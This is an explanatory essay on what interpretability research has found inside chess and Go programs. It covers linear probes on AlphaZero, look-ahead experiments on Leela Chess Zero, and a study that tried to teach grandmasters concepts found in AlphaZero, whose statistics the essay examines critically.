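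Go players have always learned by copying moves before they understand them. When a master wins with a new opening, others take it up. Over years of play they work out the reasons for it, or someone refutes it and it disappears. Players can imitate a program in the same way, and one who copies the 3-3 invasion today may understand it in five years. But students could ask a human master what a move was for and argue with the answer. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study of a decade of Korean Go broadcasts, records how commentators now handle the programs' choices. One simply told the audience, "It says to block on this side now." A commentator said another move was the AI's answer, but "honestly it is hard for a human to find".

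## Finding human chess concepts inside neural networks

Players who study a program's moves see only its output, but researchers who have the network itself can also look in its activations for familiar chess ideas, such as an exposed king or a pinned pawn. AlphaZero is a good subject for this because it learned chess by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up its concepts from human games. Networks trained on photographs or text also often contain recognisable human concepts, but people produced that data and sometimes chose the labels.

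### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple weighted sum of activations, which researchers fit to test whether they can read a known concept from them. They begin by writing the concept as a function c of the position. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the side to move still has both its bishops and 0 if it doesn't. They then run many positions through the network and record the activations z of one layer. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes

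g(z) = σ(w·z + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a concept with many possible values, such as the difference in pawns, the probe is just w·z + b. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b to make

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

as small as possible. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

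Suppose a layer had only three activations, and fitting gave the weights 2, 0 and −1 and the constant −0.4. A position with activations 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 gives 1.6 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, which is above one half, so the probe's output is yes. A position with activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 gives −0.6, and σ(−0.6) is about 0.35, so the output is no.

A real layer has thousands of activations, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit its own examples partly by luck. Researchers therefore score it on positions they did not use for fitting. For yes-or-no concepts, they can rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, which turns an accuracy of 90 per cent into a score of 0.8. For other concepts, they use

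r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average of c. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0.

A high score can mean very little, because the network's input already lists which piece stands on which square. A probe can count pawns from that list without any help from the network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (journal version, 2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their scores with those of two baseline probes, one fitted to the raw input and the other to the same network before training, when its parameters were random. Only a score above both baselines shows that training made the concept easier to read from the network.

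### What AlphaZero learned, and when

McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 human games picked at random from the ChessBase archive. Their concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as mobility and king safety, and 116 that they programmed themselves, such as whether the opponent is threatening mate on the next move. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at many points in a training run of a million steps. They fitted each probe to between 50,000 and 100,000 positions and scored it on up to 30,000 others.

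Scores for many of the concepts stayed low in every layer until about step 32,000, roughly 3 per cent of the way through training. After that, they rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off by about layer 10. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the bishop pair was clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers. The score for a threatened mate kept rising through the whole network, which makes sense for a concept that requires looking a move ahead.

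Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as it grew stronger, and then harder. The network may still have represented threats, but in a way that diverged from Stockfish's formula or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search follows them to the end. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate the rest of an exchange because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through.

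They also tried to predict the network's value estimate from human concepts. When they used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled after about 128,000 training steps, close to the piece values beginners learn. With broader concepts, material and space mattered from step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about step 32,000.

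Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, reached a similar order by studying games. Before he had seen the other results, he compared versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. The earliest had only a crude idea of what the pieces were worth and lost all 100 games to the next. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step one by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, and Kramnik put this down mainly to its better judgement of king safety. The last version was better still at telling which attacks would succeed, and could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material. (The published result of that match, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, accounts for only 80 of the 100 games.)

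AlphaZero's openings changed quickly in the same period. At the start of training, the network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. Standard openings took over between steps 25,000 and 60,000, and by the end the spread of probabilities was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human openings, by contrast, became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, almost everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. But those records leave out most beginners' games, while AlphaZero's history includes the games it played as a beginner.

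AlphaZero's preference between two moves can vary with the random starting point of its training. In the Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening, many players consider a certain pawn move and the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik championed at the top level, equally good replies on Black's third move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move 86 and 89 per cent. A student who saw only one of these networks could easily have concluded that the other reply was a mistake.

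### Patterns without a name

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. The levelling-off after layer 10 suggests that this limitation is serious, because the later layers must be either choosing the move or computing features that the probes did not test for.

McGrath and colleagues therefore also looked for patterns without specifying any concepts. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few recurring patterns with no negative entries. A person can then look at where on the board each pattern is strong and try to name it. Some patterns were recognisable, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to grandmasters. Other researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, a more recent way of splitting activations into features.

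### Readable is not the same as used

A good probe score shows that information about a concept is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. For example, Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces, could be read from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last layer. It also had almost no weight in predicting the network's value estimate, so AlphaZero apparently did not use it directly to judge the position. This evidence is still only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge about their probes in general.

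To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers change its activations and observe the effect on its output. They can set some activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from another position (patching), or push them in a chosen direction (steering). If the probability of a move changes as researchers would expect from the concept, the network was probably using it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, although a large enough push can produce activations that no real position would, and the network's response to those may be a poor guide to how it ordinarily plays.

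### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

The most thorough experiments of this kind concern Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program built on AlphaZero's method. (Leela Zero is a separate program that plays Go.) In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the chess program's tree search and studied only the network's move probabilities. They wanted to know whether the network works out later moves to choose the first, all in a single pass through its 15 layers.

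The network's design makes this easier to investigate. It is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between the squares, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much each square receives from each of the others.

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. Chess players usually count a turn by each side as one move, but Jenner and colleagues count every turn separately, so the rook's move is the third.

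They then chose a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the solution but hardly affected the weaker network's output. Next they ran the original position through Leela, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how much this changed the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

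Replacing the activations of the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, the one with the largest effect reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, information stored on h4, where the third move would land, therefore helps determine whether the network plays the knight to g6.

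One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the head's attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. Setting the head's 4,095 other weights to zero had much less effect.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues fitted a probe that compares pairs of squares. Given the square of the first move, it identified the square of the third with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The interventions make this result convincing because they show that the network also uses the information.

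The evidence applies to a narrow range of positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so the results show that Leela can look ahead but not how often it does. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, up from 47 per cent before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent.

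*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network. The square of the fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle, and the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, left faint traces. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the follow-up to one of them often raised the probability of the other, so the activations hold more than one line of play at a time. But the results varied widely with the pattern of captures and with whether the line ended in mate. Cruz could not determine whether the network was truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

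### Right moves that later layers discard

A network may work out the solution to a puzzle and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the final part of Leela's network, which turns activations into move probabilities, to the earlier layers. This showed which move the network would have chosen at each stage. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but no longer did in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles".

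They repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of these puzzles and found much the same signs of look-ahead. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles that Leela solved. About 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. In the late layers, the probabilities shifted towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

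Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this shift was the cause by steering the activations of a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but no longer solved 129 others.

The steering result is less clear-cut than it looks. On the general set, the same steering also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, so there was no discarded solution to recover. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and checks, so making the network more aggressive should help whether or not it had already found the answer. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the late preference for safety seems to matter. It is harder to say how many of the forgotten solutions came from look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues selected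 cases in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still top-ranked just before the final layer. When they cut the link from the third move to the first, the correct move lost its top rank in only 30 per cent of these cases, though other links may carry the same information.

Still, the study shows that a network can use information about a future move without playing the right first move, because the information may not raise that move's probability enough. Someone who found the look-ahead and predicted from it alone that the network would play the right move would have been wrong in all these puzzles.

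The more recent *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar failure through a single position. The researchers split the computations of a newer Leela network into thousands of features without deciding beforehand what these should represent. They named some features by looking at the squares where they were active, then checked the names against explicit rules. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Nearly all the squares where it was active fit the rule, but it was active on only about a quarter of the squares that did, so the name is too broad.

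In the position Lin and colleagues examined, White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, less than the 35.8 per cent it gave to a pawn capture. When the researchers copied the rook feature onto h7, as if Black's rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent, which indicates that the feature represents the rook's defence of a square.

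Lin and colleagues also found part of the reason the network underrated the mating move. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the move's probability to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn on the board and switching off the feature that registers it had almost the same effect. They interpret this as the network putting too much weight on defence, much as Sandmann's group found. Their account is detailed but covers only one position, and they say that many features remain hard to interpret.

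### Concepts in shuffled positions

Nearly all of these results come from standard chess, where the pieces always start on the same squares and many positions resemble one another. A probe that seems to detect "a strong knight" might instead be detecting a typical arrangement of pieces that often goes with one. Researchers can check for this with Chess960, which keeps the rules of movement but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are of little use.

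For *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues collected 240 Chess960 positions labelled by strong players, 40 for each of six concepts. The concepts included control of the centre, open files and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a pawn supports the knight. They tested the larger network by Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play, so the results don't carry over directly to AlphaZero or Leela.

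They fitted three kinds of probe to standard positions and then tested them on Chess960. These are the results for the most accurate kind:

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advance of the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advance of the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
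| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. Their own figures show a smaller drop, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaging 7.6 across all three kinds of probe and six concepts. For the probes in the table, accuracy on Chess960 stays above 70 per cent, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Much of the information they detect therefore remains when the pieces' starting positions are shuffled.

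The drop also has other possible causes. Different people chose and labelled the two sets of positions, and a probe fitted to one set may have picked up peculiarities of that set. Probes fitted only to Chess960 positions often did no better, but they had far fewer examples to learn from. Above all, the study contains no interventions, so it measures how easily a probe can detect a concept but doesn't show whether the network uses that concept to choose a move.

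The same caution applies to the study's other main finding, that accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe this fall as a drift towards alien representations. But the last layers only have to produce an evaluation of the move, so they can drop information about knight outposts once earlier layers have used it.

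Having a network play from shuffled positions tests more directly whether its knowledge carries over. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports such tests for another transformer, trained to imitate moves. The model followed the rules even in positions very unlike its training data. In Chess960 it adapted its strategy only partly and played worse than programs that search. Against human players on Lichess, who could not rely on memorised openings either, it did nearly as well as in standard chess.

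## Teaching grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without naming any beforehand, so that they could find ones a linear probe would miss. They discarded candidates that seemed useless or familiar, then tested whether four of the world's strongest chess players could learn some of the rest from examples. This is the fullest attempt so far to turn what a game program has learned into something people can use.

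### From two lines of play to a vector

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain plans spanning several moves, so they used AlphaZero's tree search as well as its network.

To find suitable positions, Schut and colleagues used 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself from a range of standard openings. They compared the final version of AlphaZero with one saved after 512,000 training steps, which was 75 Elo points weaker, and kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves. Whatever explains such a disagreement is unlikely to be elementary, because AlphaZero learned it late, when it already played very well. It could still be unimportant, like AlphaZero's varying preferences in the Ruy Lopez.

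For each position, the researchers ran the tree search and recorded the line of play it chose, including both sides' expected moves. They also recorded a worse line that the search had explored but had either valued clearly lower or visited less often.

The last step was to look for a vector that separates the two lines. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of the worse one. The method looks for the vector v that makes

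‖v‖₁ = Σ|vᵢ|

as small as possible while, at every step t up to T,

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻.

T was 5 or 10. As with a linear probe, keeping the weights small pushes most of them to zero. If the plan is to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has three activations. Subtracting the worse line's activations from the chosen line's gives 0.3, −0.2 and 0 after one move, and 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 after two. Weighting these differences by the vector (1, 0, 0) gives 0.3 and 0.1, so this vector satisfies both inequalities with a single nonzero weight. The vector (0, 1, 0) fails the first inequality because it gives −0.2 after one move.

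As written, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. A working program has to rule this out, for example by requiring the left side of each inequality to exceed the right by a fixed margin.

A more serious problem is that almost any position will yield some vector, because a vector in layer 19 has 16,384 weights to choose and few constraints on them. Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off later in the plan, but this still gives only a few dozen inequalities. A vector that satisfies them may capture the reason for a plan or just an accidental difference between a few lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their candidates were familiar concepts or applied to only one position.

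The researchers first tested the method on concepts that already had names. In layer 19, the inequalities held for 99 per cent of new examples when the concept was the presence of a certain piece, 92 per cent for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and 76 per cent for the terms of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a puzzle theme, the network solved more puzzles with that theme, so the vectors can affect which move it selects, at least for known concepts.

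### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's games for prototypes, other positions where the same vector also separates the chosen line from a worse one. Their student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

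For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student that studied prototypes learned to solve new prototypes much faster. After 50 passes through a small set, it did as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But it also did better than the other copy on random positions. The prototypes were apparently good training material in general, so only part of the improvement can be due to the particular concept.

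This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20 per cent limit on agreement between student and teacher. Many concepts may have been removed because every version of AlphaZero agreed with the teacher too often to serve as a student, not because a student failed to learn them.

The second filter is meant to remove concepts that already occur in human play. It relies on a comparison of ranks. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. If the activations for every position were mixtures of the same three patterns, the rank would be 3. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network:

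| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5 per cent more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3.5 per cent more in layer 23, although they span slightly fewer at the input. Schut and colleagues treat the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. This is weak evidence, because a direction is not necessarily a concept. The network also trained on AlphaZero's own games, so it may simply draw finer distinctions among the kinds of position that occur in them.

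To score each vector, the researchers rebuilt it as closely as possible from k directions taken from the human games, and then from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the first error minus the second. They kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

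The comparison somewhat favours AlphaZero because the vectors came from its games. Human games also record only the moves that players chose, not the ideas they considered and rejected. A vector can therefore pass this filter even if grandmasters know the idea well.

### Concept or calculation?

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are on the right side of the board, where Black's king is poorly protected. According to Schut and colleagues, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero moves the queen back to c1, on White's first row. From there the queen can go to c4, and the other pieces follow it towards the left side.

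The retreat takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise. But the direct attack can't break through, and Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps an advantage. The grandmaster given this position chose the capture and thought it was White's only way to equalise.

A non-player can follow the explanation that White regroups on the other side because the attack has stalled. Chess teachers already give that advice, but the grandmaster didn't see that it applied here. A student can't learn from the explanation how to recognise the next such position.

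In another puzzle, the result depends on where one black pawn stands. White wants a bishop on e3. The grandmaster moved it there at once, but AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where Black is likely to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. White loses no time, because Black has also used a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it is still on h7.

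In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger on the chess site Lichess uses this puzzle to question how much knowledge the grandmasters lacked. The blogger argues that players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. Provoking a weak pawn move is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues themselves say. The grandmaster may have missed the bishop move because a queen sacrifice is hard to calculate that far ahead.

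Some of the other puzzles support this objection. In one, AlphaZero moves its queen into a corner, away from its king. The move is safe only because of a tactic available a few moves later, and a grandmaster who saw the solution said that leaving the queens on the board would have been worrying. Schut and colleagues attribute this choice to AlphaZero's greater computing capacity, which people can't acquire. They argue that people may still be able to learn ideas that AlphaZero used this capacity to find.

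The grandmasters' comments on novelty were mixed. They called some of the ideas "something new" or "not natural". But one player, who had chosen a sacrifice where AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move, described AlphaZero's choice as "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

The teaching experiment could help distinguish the two readings. Nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour, so if grandmasters improve on new puzzles after studying a few examples, they have probably learned something other than how to calculate better.

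### The experiment

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world championship titles of various kinds. The published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had already studied earlier versions of AlphaZero for the work with McGrath and colleagues, so he, at least, was familiar with its style.

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, different ones for each player, and worked at home in three phases:

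1. In two hours, they solved four puzzles for each concept. They gave the move they would play and wrote down their thoughts.
2. In one hour, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and a few alternatives.
3. In another two hours, they solved four new puzzles for each concept.

For 12 puzzles, this comes to ten minutes per puzzle and five per solution. The players received no explanation in words, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the written reasoning was right.

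The preprint gives the results as percentages, and the journal version gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |
| All four (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25 to 47 |

The last row is not in either version of the paper. The fourth grandmaster's result is also slightly inconsistent. The journal version gives a gain of 6 percentage points, but going from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15 is a gain of 9. A score of 7 out of 16 would match both the 6-point gain and the preprint's figure of 44 per cent. With 16 puzzles instead of 15, the overall score after teaching would be 46 per cent.

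### How much did they learn?

The grandmasters solved 11 more puzzles after the lesson than before. If every puzzle is an independent trial, the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points, so the improvement could be very small or very large. Five of the 11 came from the player who had solved none before the lesson and so could not have done worse.

In the journal version, Schut and colleagues also compare the results by concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero.

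The standard error can't be that small if it describes the variation between concepts. The changes are whole numbers of puzzles and add up to 11. They vary least with five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one, which still gives a standard error of about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be statistically significant by the usual standard but much less decisive.

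A simpler test counts only whether each score rose or fell. If each of the ten concept scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have moved in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time.

The experiment had no control group, so even a real improvement would not show that the players learned these particular concepts. No players solved the second set of puzzles without studying the first, and none studied other AlphaZero positions instead. Schut and colleagues did make the second comparison with the student networks, and found that part of the learning was general.

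The players were also given different puzzles before and after the lesson so that they couldn't rely on remembered answers. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents systematic bias but doesn't ensure that the sets were equally difficult. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle can raise the score for a concept by 25 percentage points.

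General practice could explain much of the gain. After seeing a dozen solutions, a grandmaster knows that the answer is often a quiet move that looks wrong, and may start to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas and are arguably less susceptible to this priming. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that routine searching had not been enough to find the moves.

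A small change to the design could have tested this. Each grandmaster could also have solved new puzzles for concepts that only the others had studied. If they had improved just as much on those, that would mean they had learned what AlphaZero's puzzles are like in general.

The scoring is also circular, like grading Go players with Leela Zero, because only AlphaZero's move counts as correct. Before the experiment, Schut and colleagues checked that AlphaZero's evaluation of each position was reliable, but they did not require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives. They worried that this requirement would remove interesting strategic puzzles and leave mostly tactical ones.

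In one position, Black can draw in several ways, and AlphaZero chose a pawn move that draws immediately. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", arguing that other moves carried no risk and gave White a chance to go wrong. The moves are equally good against a perfect opponent, but the grandmaster was probably right about playing against a human. In another drawn position, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred moving it to e1 or moving the king. Schut and colleagues present this puzzle as a shortcoming of their method, because many other moves were also viable.

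The scoring could also underestimate what the players learned. In the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. On the other hand, the scoring could overestimate their learning. The rule about wrong reasoning left some answers to the marker's judgement, and a player who has just read AlphaZero's lines may find it easier to give the expected reasons.

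The preprint also describes a grandmaster who apparently did not learn a concept that involved giving up a pawn to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first phase but missed some of the follow-up. In the final phase, the grandmaster considered the right pawn advance but rejected it because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as harmless. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may need more examples.

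The research group's page for the article calls the experiment a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept. The journal version says that a larger study is needed for statistical conclusions, and that giving the players more time, or letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero, might help them learn more. Its abstract is less cautious, stating that the study shows such teaching is possible at the highest human level. The results are consistent with that claim, but general practice could explain them nearly as well.

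Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with grandmasters. The puzzles are public, but AlphaZero's code and games are not, and Schut and colleagues withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy. Other researchers have continued the search for concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of better and worse lines of play, using a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. Its code is public. Lomasov and colleagues also used sparse vectors, but only for concepts that people had already labelled. Neither project settles whether grandmasters can be taught new concepts, which would require a study with more players and a control group.

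### Concepts without names

Schut and colleagues never gave the grandmasters a description of a concept, and they have trouble describing the concepts themselves. They say a label for the queen's retreat would oversimplify it, and offer only "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". For the concept with the bishop and the provoked pawn, they admit it may not be clear what the examples have in common.

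To interpret the vectors, the researchers built a graph of which concepts tend to occur together. The bishop concept was connected to two familiar ones, gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the graph contains 180,609 connections, 29 per cent of all those possible, so a single connection is weak evidence of what a concept means. The method also produced many near-duplicates, and the researchers had to remove 580 of the 1,371 concepts because they were almost perfectly correlated with others.

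If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned them from examples, without definitions. But a concept that nobody can describe is hard to distinguish from a loose collection of difficult puzzles. One way to check would be to ask strong players to sort a mixed set of prototypes into groups. If players who had studied the examples produced groups that matched one another's and those defined by the vectors, that would be evidence that the prototypes in each group share a concept.

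Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for the concepts that machines use. Kim also co-wrote the AlphaZero study. Chess players developed words such as "fork" and "pin" by playing and discussing games together. Without these words, every conversation about a game would be much longer.

They also think new words would help keep researchers from reading human ideas into models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single activation in a language model that correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Readers who see that familiar word may assume the activation represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has worked out.

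One objection is that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may always be possible, but consider it impractical. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe a house every time and would find it hard to form new expressions such as "houseboat". Others expect human and machine concepts to converge as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues think systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap.

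Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a language model by adding a new word and adjusting only the numbers that represent it. One such word controls the length of the model's answers and another makes them more varied. A third stands for what the model rates as a good answer, so people can use it in prompts to see what kinds of answers the model rates highly. With the first two words, the model learns human concepts, whereas chess players would need to learn the machine's. The third only refers to a machine concept and, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, having a word for a concept doesn't mean that anyone understands it.

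They cite the AlphaZero study as evidence that concepts can be "alien, but learnable", and describe the teaching as successful without repeating the warnings about the study's size. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and that it differs from people in which ideas it applies to a given position. The study doesn't show that players lacked words for these ideas. Having a new word for regrouping on the other side of the board would not have helped the grandmaster see that it was time to do it.

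Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how well existing words explain engine moves. They took 100 positions from master games and asked eight language models to explain why Stockfish ranked one move above another. Each model received four boards that could arise after the better move and four that could arise after the worse one. It then proposed motifs, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", written as short programs that return true or false for any board.

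Press and Golubev tested each motif on 24 new boards in three groups of eight. Boards in the first group came after the better move, and boards in the second came after the worse move. Boards in the third also came after the better move, but the player had since made a mistake and lost the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. The motif about the pawn on d6 separated the first two groups but failed on the third, because the pawn was still there after the advantage was gone.

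When the researchers simply asked the models for motifs, the models averaged between 3.1 and 17.3 per cent. Press and Golubev then had each model build a collection of motifs that occur more often in winning than in losing positions, and selected explanations from it. This raised the averages to between 17.4 and 29.6 per cent. The measure is severe. A program that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35 per cent, and real motifs can do worse because they tend to hold for all the boards in a group or for none. Even the best method usually failed to find a description that applied to all three groups.

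Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations produced by the two methods. They preferred those from the new method in 59.9 per cent of 232 comparisons, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, which includes an even split. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed on the better explanation only 63 per cent of the time.

The models may have scored low because they had trouble telling which motif applied, rather than because existing terms were inadequate. When Press and Golubev used the answers to pick the best motif for each position from all those the eight models had selected, the average rose to 66 per cent. Choosing with hindsight from as many as 24 motifs inflates that figure, but it suggests that a usable description in existing terms was often available.

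## KataGo: a superhuman program that a trained amateur can beat

People usually trust a program's moves because it wins, whether or not they can learn its concepts. Go professionals train with programs every day for this reason. But in 2022, researchers trained a program that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in nearly every game. Beginners can beat the new program. One of the researchers later learned to beat KataGo in the same way without a computer's help.

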